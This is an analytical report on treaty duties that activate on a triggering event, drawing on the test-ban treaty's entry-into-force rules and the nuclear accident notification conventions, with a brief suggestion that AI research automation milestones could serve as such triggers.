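# Treaty Obligations That Activate on a Triggering Event, and What They Teach About AI Research Milestones

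## What a dormant obligation is

A dormant obligation is a duty that states have already accepted in an international agreement but need not perform until a stated event, called the trigger, occurs. Such duties are common. A member of a military alliance has to defend its allies only if they are attacked, and a state has to house and feed enemy prisoners only once it holds some, although its duties toward them are already law in peacetime. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, considers it evident that treaties on the conduct of war apply once an armed conflict begins, and no parliament has to vote on them again at that point.

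Some of the terms in this report come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for making and changing treaties. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, even if it is called a "convention", "protocol" or "charter". Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding, usually some time after its representative signs the text. Entry into force is the moment the treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it. The text normally sets that moment; if it does not, the treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. A party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force.

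An amendment is a later change to the treaty. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and the others remain bound by the old text. A binding decision is a ruling by a body that draws its power from a treaty, such as the UN Security Council, and states must follow it without ratifying anything new. In *Pactum de negotiando and pactum de contrahendo as International Obligations*, Mik (2020) contrasts the Council's recommendations on settling disputes, which states may lawfully ignore, with a binding resolution, which could oblige warring states to negotiate a ceasefire or even sign a peace treaty.

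### The definition and its near relatives

Contract law has the most exact account of a dormant obligation. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 5*, part of a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, defines a "suspensive condition" as a provision that makes an obligation take effect only if an uncertain future event occurs. Two of the distinctions in these rules carry over well to treaties, although the rules do not govern them.

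The event has to be uncertain. A duty to deliver goods on 10 October, or one that begins when somebody dies, is only postponed, because the date will arrive and the person will die. The event must also be at least partly outside the control of whoever owes the duty. If a document provides for a sale "if A decides to sell", A owes nothing, not even conditionally. A treaty under which a state must stop some activity whenever it decides that it ought to stop would have the same defect. But UNIDROIT treats a merger that needs a board's approval as a true conditional obligation where the law forbids the board to withhold approval unreasonably. A party can therefore make the decision itself and still owe something, if it must decide on grounds other than its own preference.

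Four other arrangements resemble a dormant obligation, and the easiest to confuse with it is a continuing duty, which a state must perform all the time. The UN Watercourses Convention, a global treaty on shared rivers and lakes, contains both a continuing duty and a dormant obligation in its part on "Harmful Conditions and Emergency Situations". Article 27 obliges states to take measures that prevent or mitigate floods, droughts and other harm. Article 28 requires a state to notify others "without delay" of an emergency that begins in its territory. Both articles can apply to the same rising river at different times, but in a dry year a state can breach Article 27 by neglecting its flood defences while having nothing to report under Article 28.

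When a treaty has not entered into force, the whole treaty is pending, rather than a single obligation within it. Until it enters into force, a state that has signed or ratified it has only a limited duty under the Vienna Convention to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state with a dormant obligation is already a party to the treaty, so it cannot claim when the triggering event occurs that it never agreed.

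In 1895 Chile and Bolivia signed a treaty that contained a conditional duty but never entered into force, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018*. Chile would transfer the provinces of Tacna and Arica to Bolivia if it gained permanent sovereignty over them, either by direct negotiation or through a plebiscite that had yet to be held. If it failed to gain them, it would cede other land instead. But the two governments also agreed that the treaty would enter into force only once both congresses had approved a clarifying protocol, and the congresses never did. So when Chile secured Arica in 1929, in a settlement that left Tacna to Peru, it owed Bolivia nothing under the treaty.

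The same dispute later produced a leading case on promises to negotiate. Bolivia asked the court to find that Chile had a duty to negotiate Bolivia's access to the Pacific. The judges explained that a state may bind itself to negotiate, and must then do so in good faith and with reasonable regard for the other side's interests, but that such a duty "does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement". They found that Chile had not bound itself even to negotiate. A dormant obligation differs because its terms are already settled, so the parties have only to perform them when the event occurs.

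In a middle case, a promise to agree comes close to a duty with fixed content because a third party can settle the terms if the parties disagree. Mik distinguishes a promise to negotiate from a promise to conclude an agreement. One of his examples comes from the Treaty of Versailles, which required Germany and Poland to enter into certain conventions within a year and let the Council of the League of Nations settle the terms if the two disagreed.

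The last related concept is the release clause, which frees a state from a duty when an event occurs. For example, a treaty may let a party withdraw if events have endangered its supreme interests. UNIDROIT calls the contract version a "resolutive condition" and illustrates it with a fund manager whose appointment ends if the manager loses its licence. Release clauses and dormant obligations raise many of the same problems of proof, but a false claim that the event has happened removes a duty under a release clause and imposes one under a dormant obligation.

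### Five questions, and a river

Any dormant obligation has to answer five questions, whether or not its drafters thought about them:

1. What event counts?
2. Who can observe it?
3. Who decides that it has happened?
4. What happens if nobody decides?
5. What duty follows, and how does it end?

Two imaginary states, Upland and Lowland, share a river, and Upland has a dam. They agree by treaty that in a flood emergency Upland will warn Lowland and hold back water behind the dam, even though this means generating less electricity and leaving some fields wet.

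The states need to describe the event that triggers the duty. They could borrow from the UN Watercourses Convention, which defines an emergency as a situation that causes, or imminently threatens, serious harm and that results suddenly from natural causes or human conduct. That covers nearly everything Lowland fears, including a dam failure, but the states could end up arguing over "serious" and "imminent" during an emergency. So they agree instead that the duty begins when the water at a certain gauge passes seven metres. Anyone can check the reading, but it is only a proxy for the danger to Lowland, since a cloudburst below the gauge could flood its towns while the reading stays at five.

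The gauge is in Upland. If only Upland's engineers can read it, Lowland depends for its warning on the state that will pay for the response. A commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 28* reports that "without delay" has been read as "upon learning of the emergency". On that reading, the duty to notify begins only when the upstream state learns of the emergency, and a state that doesn't check the gauge may not learn of it. Model flood provisions from UNECE (2006), the UN's economic commission for Europe, pair the duty to inform with coordinated or joint systems, and Lowland would be wise to insist on a live feed from the gauge.

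An observer is anyone who can detect the event. The decider, whose finding activates the duty, may be someone else. Lowland may see a reading of 7.2 metres while Upland maintains that the instrument is faulty. The treaty could make the reading conclusive or give the decision to a commission with one engineer from each state.

Suppose the treaty leaves the decision to the commission, and the engineers disagree. If the treaty has no rule for a deadlock, the duty does not begin, so Upland's engineer in effect has a veto. If the treaty instead provides that the duty begins after two hours unless both engineers find that there is no emergency, Lowland's engineer can bring the duty into force by refusing to agree to that finding. The default therefore determines which state benefits from a deadlock, even when the commission, the gauge and the evidence are the same.

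Finally, the treaty sets out the duty itself. Upland must send a warning at once and hold back water, up to a stated level in its reservoir, until the gauge has stayed below six metres for a full day. It must hold water back for no more than ten days unless both states extend the period. Without an end point, Upland would be promising to run its dam for Lowland's benefit indefinitely, and it would probably refuse to sign. The treaty should also settle whether the duty covers actions taken before the trigger. Under UNIDROIT's ordinary rule it does not, so Upland would owe nothing for water it released the day before.

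A state that dislikes the duty may also try to stop the trigger from operating. In an example from UNIDROIT, a software supplier's obligation depends on an independent engineer's approval, and the supplier bribes the engineer to refuse it. The supplier may not rely on that refusal. By the same reasoning, Upland could not disconnect the gauge and then plead that no reading had reached seven metres. But somebody has to discover that the gauge was disconnected and establish why, so the questions about who observes and who decides apply here too.

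### Two ways for a trigger to fail

A trigger can activate the duty when the event the parties cared about has not occurred, or fail to activate it when the event has occurred. Suppose Upland and Lowland consult fifty years of records before choosing a threshold. They find forty episodes of high water, ten of which became damaging floods. The table gives invented results for three possible thresholds.

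| Gauge threshold | Times the duty would have begun | False alarms | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 7 metres | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 metres | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more floods to be missed. Some episodes that reach only six and a half metres turn into floods and others do not. The gauge readings are the same for both, so any threshold will misclassify some of them.

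The best line depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed flood as *k* units, the total is 15 at six metres, 4 + 2*k* at seven and 5*k* at eight. Eight metres is best if a missed flood is no worse than a false alarm, seven if it is three times as bad, and six, despite the extra false alarms, if it is ten times as bad. But the two states do not share one value of *k*, because Upland pays for the false alarms and Lowland suffers the missed floods. When they argue about hydrology, they may therefore be disagreeing about money.

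Voting rules involve the same tradeoff. Requiring both engineers to agree before the duty begins makes false alarms less likely but missed floods more likely. Letting either engineer activate it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once requires better information. A second gauge upstream, or rainfall data, would help the states distinguish some of the dangerous episodes from the harmless ones, but it would cost money and require Upland to give its neighbour more access. The states can also make mistakes less serious by requiring only a warning at six metres and leaving the more burdensome duty to hold back water until eight.

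### Why states agree before the event

The most obvious reason to agree on a duty in advance is speed. A flood can cross a border in hours, while a new treaty must be negotiated, signed and ratified, and an amendment doesn't bind any party that declines it. States that have already agreed on the duty only have to decide whether the trigger has occurred.

The other reason is that, before the event, a state may not know whether it will give help or need it, which makes a rule that is fair to both positions easier to accept. Afterwards, the likely losers know who they are, so agreement is harder. Bolivia and Chile both knew whose territory was at stake when they discussed Bolivia's access to the sea on and off from the 1920s until 2011, and they reached no agreement on it. One dispute with a war behind it proves little in general, but it illustrates the difficulty. Agreeing early does not always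 provide this helpful uncertainty. Upland will be upstream in every flood, so it has no reason to accept the costly part of the bargain out of caution about its own future. Lowland will probably have to offer something in return, such as a yearly payment or a share of the lost electricity revenue.

Agreeing in advance also has drawbacks. The parties give up the freedom to decide the case on its merits when it arrives, which may be what they want most in a crisis. They have to describe an event they have not yet seen, and if the river shifts its course, the gauge reading in the treaty may no longer mean much. Somebody must maintain the gauge and answer the telephone through years when nothing happens. A distant duty is also easy to promise, because the government that signs can take the credit and leave a successor to find out whether the country will perform it.

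An AI research automation milestone, a defined level at which AI performs or speeds up the research that produces better AI, is a possible trigger of this kind. The definition could refer to the share of the research that AI carries out or to how much AI speeds it up. AI could do a large share without speeding the research up much, since it might take over many routine tasks while the slowest step still depends on people. The milestone can also arrive well before the more dramatic possibility that Anthropic has called "recursive self-improvement", which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* explains as AI models able to train their own, more advanced successors. Reaching a milestone creates no legal duty by itself, so states would have to attach one in advance. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins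 to suggest this by proposing to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

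## Treaties that wait for named states to join

Meeting a treaty's entry-into-force condition activates the whole treaty, including any other triggers in the text. The condition usually requires a minimum number of states, or particular states, to ratify. An agreement about an AI research milestone would therefore have two conditions in sequence, entry into force and then the milestone. If AI reached the milestone before the treaty entered into force, no state would owe anything under it.

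Ratification is much easier to observe than a flood, because a state ratifies by depositing a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the count. But each state can decide whether to ratify on any grounds it likes, and the treaty stays dormant unless the named states ratify.

Some treaties need only a set number of ratifications to enter into force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, needed fifty and entered into force in January 2021; the WHO Pandemic Agreement needs sixty. Under this rule no single state can block a treaty, but the treaty can take effect regardless of which states join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty. Other treaties also require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of the regulated activity. For the Montreal Protocol, this was two-thirds of the world's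 consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. The strictest rule requires ratification by every state on a named list.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised states that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions and Russia for 17.4%. Neither could block the protocol alone, because the other industrialised states accounted for 63.9% without the United States and 82.6% without Russia.

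That changed in March 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the protocol. The remaining states now had only 8.9 percentage points to spare, and Russia's share was almost twice that. The 55th state ratified in May 2002, but the emissions condition delayed the protocol for another two and a half years. Russia used the time to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the deal would help Kyoto's prospects. Russia ratified that November, which raised the total from about 44% to 61.6%, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

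The Paris Agreement of December 2015 kept both thresholds but measured the 55% against the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. China accounted for about 20% and the United States for about 18%, so the other countries, with about 62%, could have met that threshold without them. Both countries joined at the same time in September 2016. The agreement met its conditions on 5 October and entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption. Russia did not join until 2019, but this did not delay the agreement's entry into force.

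The formula only partly explains why the Paris Agreement entered into force quickly. Paris lets each state choose its own emissions target, so joining was less demanding than accepting a limit under Kyoto, and many governments wanted the agreement in force before the American election of November 2016. But the formula did help. Because it used shares of global emissions, each state's share was smaller, and no single government could block the agreement and demand concessions in return for joining.

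Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that has entered into force does not normally end because its membership later falls below the entry threshold. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, and the agreement continued. A treaty has no such protection before it enters into force, and a state that withdraws its ratification moves it further from the threshold.

### The test ban and its 44 states

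The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. A partial ban in 1963 covered tests above ground, underwater and in space, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground, according to *30 years later* (2026), a history by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. Negotiations on a full ban began in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, and India refused to join the consensus. According to *History of the Treaty*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), India objected that the nuclear powers had accepted no deadline for disarming, and that the rule for the treaty's entry into force was unprecedented and contrary to customary law. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996.

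The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it, under Article XIV as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). The drafters listed the states that had taken part in the Conference on Disarmament's 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of power or research reactors. Owning a reactor was a proxy for being able to build a bomb. It was broad enough to include Peru and Bangladesh, and either could have blocked the treaty as effectively as the United States by not ratifying it.

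Article XIV also provides a weak remedy. If the treaty has not entered into force after three years, the ratifying states may hold conferences and agree by consensus on ways to speed up ratification. They have done so since 1999, most recently in September 2025, but they cannot waive a missing ratification. They also cannot amend the treaty to remove a state from the list, because the amendment procedure becomes available only after entry into force.

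Nine of the 44 are missing.

| State | Position | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | The Senate voted it down in 1999; opponents doubted that inspectors could verify a ban and that untested weapons would stay reliable |
| China | Signed | Many analysts think Beijing is waiting for Washington |
| Russia | Signed; ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 | Cites the American failure to ratify |
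| Israel | Signed | Worries about abuse of inspections and its standing in the treaty's regional group |
| Egypt | Signed | Wants Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Iran | Signed | Objected to the lack of a disarmament timetable and to Israel's place in its regional group |
| India | Not signed | Objects to the entry rule and the lack of a disarmament timetable |
| Pakistan | Not signed | Has tied its signature to India's |
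| North Korea | Not signed | Has built and tested a nuclear arsenal |

Several of these states are waiting for one another to ratify, even though a state risks little by ratifying early, since the ban will not bind it until its rivals have ratified too. But an early ratifier gives up something to bargain with, and its government has to win the argument at home for a treaty that may never take effect. The American Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington.

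The count can also fall. Russia's parliament voted on 18 October 2023 to revoke the country's ratification, and Putin signed the law on 2 November. The speaker of the lower house complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years. *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty*, by ICAN, a campaign against nuclear weapons, explains that the law removed only the article on ratification and kept Russia's cooperation with the monitoring system. The treaty's exit clause, which requires six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision, applies only to parties, and a treaty that is not in force has none. The US State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012) counted 36 of the 44 as ratifiers, and the number is now 35.

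Support elsewhere has kept growing. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Tonga is not among the 44, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force.

Meanwhile, restraint among the large powers has weakened. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that a different department runs nuclear tests, and that later statements by senior officials left it unclear whether Trump meant explosions at all. Putin replied that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another participant tested,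 according to Zakharova (2026) in the Russian state outlet report *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*. Trump has also accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

### Monitoring a ban that does not yet bind

The treaty's monitoring network is already running because Article IV requires the verification system to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force. In November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission to build it beforehand. By September 2025 the network had 307 certified facilities, which detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. States send in the data on what the ratifying states call a "testing and provisional operational basis".

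The network's main trial has been North Korea's six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017, all of which it detected. Seismic stations can locate an explosion and estimate its size, but radioactive gas is better proof that it was nuclear, and the network did not always find it. About two weeks after the first test, in October 2006, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon. The 2009 test produced a clear seismic signal, but no station found xenon. A Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the 2013 test. These were fairly easy cases, since North Korea announced its tests and used a known site.

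Very small explosions are harder to identify. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026), the head of the organisation, says the network can detect a blast equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, two to three percent of the yield of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. It also registers much smaller events but cannot always establish what caused them. The negotiators meant on-site inspections and formal requests for clarification to settle such cases, but neither can be used until the treaty enters into force. The accusations against Russia and China are disputes of this sort.

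The test ban therefore has a monitoring system, but the Executive Council that would consider complaints and could order inspections does not exist yet. When North Korea tested nuclear weapons, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions under its own powers. The monitoring system also depends on continued goodwill, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems now threaten the monitoring.

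### What states owe in the meantime

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention imposes the interim duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and limits how long it lasts. A state that has signed but not ratified is bound until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified is bound only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

The American government announced in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it would not seek to ratify the test ban, but it did not formally renounce its signature, so lawyers can argue about whether its duty under Article 18 survives. They can also argue about whether the thirty-year wait for the treaty to enter into force is an undue delay. The duty is also narrow. A nuclear explosion would clearly breach it, but preparing a test site probably would not. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, so they owe nothing under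 Article 18.

Those three states have carried out every announced nuclear test since the treaty opened for signature. Floyd contrasts more than 2,000 explosions in the fifty years before that date with fewer than a dozen in the thirty years after it, and credits the treaty and its monitoring for a strong norm against testing. But the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before there was a treaty to sign. The end of the Cold War started this restraint, and the treaty may have helped to preserve it.

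States can go further than the interim duty by applying all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators held that provisional application had bound Russia to protect investors and awarded shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion. But a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

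The Test-Ban Treaty has no clause on provisional application. Only the stations operate provisionally, and nobody applies the ban itself on that basis.

### Is it worth naming the indispensable states?

The argument for a list is that no state has to give up testing while a rival remains free to continue, because each state's promise to stop takes effect only once every listed state has ratified. If the treaty instead took effect after a set number of ratifications, the states with the least to lose would join first, and the ban would bind only them.

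Every state on the list has a veto over the treaty's entry into force. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.95 to the power of 44, or about 10%. For a list of eight, it would be about 66%. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments watch one another, but they show how much each unnecessary name can reduce the chance that the treaty enters into force.

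A shorter list would not have brought the test ban into force, though. Even if the drafters had named only the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, the treaty would still lack ratifications from the United States, China and now Russia. Requiring a set number of ratifications from any states would have brought it into force long ago, but it's hard to say which states would have joined. Britain and France ratified in 1998 knowing that the ban would not bind them until the United States joined, and they might have refused had it bound them at once.

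The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions for entry into force, including ratification by every state in the region, but let each state waive them for itself. Mexico and others did so, and the treaty was in force among them by 1969. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver, so it was not bound by the ban while its rival Argentina remained outside. Both accepted the ban in 1994, after opening their nuclear facilities to each other's inspectors.

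## Nuclear accidents and the duty to report them

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn other states when an accident may send radioactive material across its border. It took effect six months after the accident that prompted it, while the Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, and Moscow did not tell its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radiation monitors at the gates of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant sounded an alarm as employees were leaving. Sweden's radiation protection institute heard about it at around ten o'clock, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986). The Swedes first suspected a leak at Forsmark, but staff of the national geological survey (SGU) took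 a spectrometer onto a roof in Uppsala and found raised radiation there too, as they recall in *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*.

Sweden's embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country. The authorities denied it, and when approached again that afternoon they still did not confirm it, the Kyiv Post reports. That evening Tass, the official news agency, acknowledged the accident. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented and reported that the radioactive cloud had travelled more than 1,000 miles to Scandinavia.

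The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which states cooperate on civilian nuclear energy, had already written guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual help, but they were not binding. On 21 May its board called for treaties, and experts from 62 states drafted two of them between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both on 26 September.

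The Early Notification Convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented by signing on the day of adoption, with no need to ratify, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The convention entered into force on 27 October, and the Soviet Union ratified it in December. It now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's page of the same title. Four are international organisations, and the rest include every state that runs a nuclear power plant.

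### What a state has to report

Under Article 1, the duty to report begins when an accident meets four conditions (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The accident must involve a listed facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The accident must be one that "has resulted or may result in an international transboundary release", and that release must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

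The list of facilities is long but leaves out nuclear weapons. It covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which is broad enough to include one on a submarine. It also covers plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, waste sites, shipments of fuel and waste, radioactive sources in hospitals, factories and laboratories, and the radioactive batteries that power some spacecraft.

An accident counts if it "may result" in a release across a border, so a state can have to warn its neighbours before anything has escaped. The early warning makes the duty useful to those neighbours, who may need hours to close schools or hand out iodine tablets. But the duty also requires a forecast from a government that may not yet know what is happening inside its own reactor.

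The fourth condition is the vaguest. The convention doesn't define "radiological safety significance" by a dose, a concentration or any other measurable quantity. The state where the accident happened has to make the first judgement of how dangerous it is to people in another country, and the IAEA has no power to make that judgement in its place. Article 1 does not make the state's own opinion conclusive, so a court could in principle find that a government had broken the convention by staying silent, but until one does, the accident can go unreported.

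Once the conditions are met, Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected "forthwith", which the convention does not define in hours. The state must then promptly supply the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, its monitoring results, the protective measures it has taken and a forecast. It only has to provide the data it has at the time, so it cannot wait for an investigation to finish. It must also send updates as the emergency develops, including when the emergency is expected to end. Every party must keep a contact point open around the clock.

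Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1, including those involving nuclear weapons, but they don't have to. The five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would do so voluntarily, and Britain repeated this when it ratified. India called the convention defective for leaving weapons out but ratified anyway, citing these "solemn assurances". Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted states to report every accident, even one with no effects abroad. Their rule would have produced many more notices, but governments would not have had to make the hardest judgement in Article 1, which is whether an accident could affect another country.

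If two parties disagree about the convention, they must first consult. If they haven't settled the dispute after a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out by declaration. More than thirty states have done so, including the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan and Israel. Of the five recognised nuclear powers, only Britain accepted the procedure. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report and gives nobody the right to inspect a suspected site.

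### Help that a state must request

The second treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, has a much simpler trigger, which is a state's request for help, made either directly to other parties or through the IAEA. Each party that receives a request must "promptly decide and notify" the requesting state whether it can help and on what terms, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). This is a duty to answer, so a party that promptly refuses has complied.

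Nobody can seriously dispute whether this trigger has occurred, because a government has either sent a request for help or it hasn't. But it won't send one unless it is willing to admit that it needs help.

The first test of the conventions came a year after they were adopted, in Goiânia, in central Brazil. A private clinic there had moved out of its building and left behind a machine for treating cancer with radioactive caesium. In September 1987 two people removed the source for its scrap value and broke it open. A junkyard owner bought the remains, noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark, and showed it to friends and relatives. Families took home fragments the size of rice grains. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), four people died, and of some 112,000 people screened, 249 were contaminated.

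Local people discovered the accident. One victim suspected the capsule and took its remains to the city's health department. A doctor recognised the signs of radiation exposure on 28 September, and the next day a physicist measured the radiation and alerted the authorities. Brazil informed the IAEA soon afterwards and requested help under the Assistance Convention, and the agency arranged for American medical experts, among others, according to the IAEA's bulletin.

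Brazil had no duty to notify anyone. It had signed the Early Notification Convention but did not ratify it until December 1990, and the worst contamination covered about one square kilometre of a city far from any border. No foreign monitor would have detected the contamination. Brazil reported the accident because it wanted help, although the publicity was harmful. Sales of the surrounding state's main products, such as cattle, cereals and cloth, fell by a quarter, and some residents faced discrimination even from their relatives.

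### Fukushima and the voluntary clause

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The IAEA learned of the danger from its own seismic specialists 56 minutes after the earthquake, and contacted Japan's nuclear regulator before the regulator contacted it. The timeline the IAEA (2011) gave its board records the regulator's first emergency message at 08:45 UTC, almost three hours after the earthquake. That message mentioned only Onagawa, a different plant. At 09:39 the IAEA asked weather centres to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi. Japan's second message, six minutes later, was the first to mention Fukushima Daiichi.

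Outsiders could react so fast because seismographs everywhere register a large earthquake. Radiation measurements came later. The agency received the first official data from another country on 22 March, and 37 states eventually sent data, as did the Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network.

Japan had sent more than 950 messages by early June, but the IAEA notes that it did so under Article 3, the voluntary clause. That article covers accidents "other than those specified in article 1", so on this classification the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl did not activate the mandatory duty. The classification makes sense only if the release could not have threatened safety in any other state, which is difficult to claim about the first days, when nobody knew how much material would escape or where the wind would take it. The classification mattered little in practice, because the IAEA runs its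 emergency system whether or not a state invokes either convention.

Japan did not invoke the Assistance Convention. It asked the IAEA for radiation experts on 15 March, after two offers of help, and the next day the agency passed on a request for robots and unmanned aircraft to the United States and France. Experts who visited Japan for the IAEA later criticised the country for never implementing the agency's emergency convention. The description in *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima* suggests that they meant the Assistance Convention. Japan still received help, but without the convention's ready-made rules on who directs the helpers, who pays them and who is liable if something goes wrong.

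### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan alerted an informal network of European laboratories that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel, in the city's air. Members in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported the same substance that day, according to *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues. The highest reading, from Romania, was at least 17,000 times the lowest level these laboratories can typically detect, but it posed no threat to health.

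On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and possible sources. All of them, including Russia, sent data, according to a compilation by the French radiation protection institute IRSN (2023), but none declared an accident.

The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak complex reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. The air contained almost nothing radioactive except ruthenium, which ruled out a reactor accident because one would have released many radioactive substances. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) adds that the cloud crossed Romania from east to west, and that four sites within 20 kilometres of Mayak had high concentrations in late September. The ruthenium came from fuel that had left its reactor only about two years earlier. Reprocessing plants usually wait at least four years before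 processing fuel, but Mayak was trying to make an unusually powerful radioactive source for an Italian physics experiment, which would have required fresher spent fuel.

Russian officials rejected this explanation. TASS reported that the national regulator had inspected Mayak and found no violations that could have caused the release. Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* stressed that the extreme readings came from Romania and Slovakia, about 3,000 kilometres away. Officials also suggested that a satellite with a radioactive battery had burned up in the atmosphere, but space organisations knew of no missing satellite.

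A Russian institute then invited foreign experts to join a commission, which met twice in 2018. The foreign members agreed that the source was probably in the Mayak region, but the Russian members dissented, and the commission reached no joint conclusion. European regulators asked for measurements at the site and received no positive answer, according to ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106*. The evidence for Mayak is strong but circumstantial, and Russia controls access to the site, where measurements could settle the question.

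It is also unclear whether the convention required a report. ASN, France's nuclear regulator, thought it did, and complained in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had come forward "as required by the 1986 convention". Reprocessing plants are on the convention's list of facilities, and *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) found that the ruthenium was consistent with civilian nuclear activity. But the cloud was harmless by the time it reached other countries. The French estimated that food might have exceeded European limits only within a few tens of kilometres of the source, and Mayak is more than 100 kilometres from the nearest foreign border. However, the test in Article 1 is whether a release "could be" significant, and an operator who has just lost control of so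 much material can't know where rain will bring it down. A warning system needs the duty to cover possible harm, but because of Russia's opt-out, no other state could take it to court to argue for that reading.

### Can neighbours replace an honest report?

No state gave the mandatory notice under Article 2 in any of these three cases. The duty did not cover Goiânia, Japan used the voluntary clause, and nobody admitted to releasing the ruthenium. This small sample suggests that the IAEA's contact points and emergency centre have been more useful than the legal trigger.

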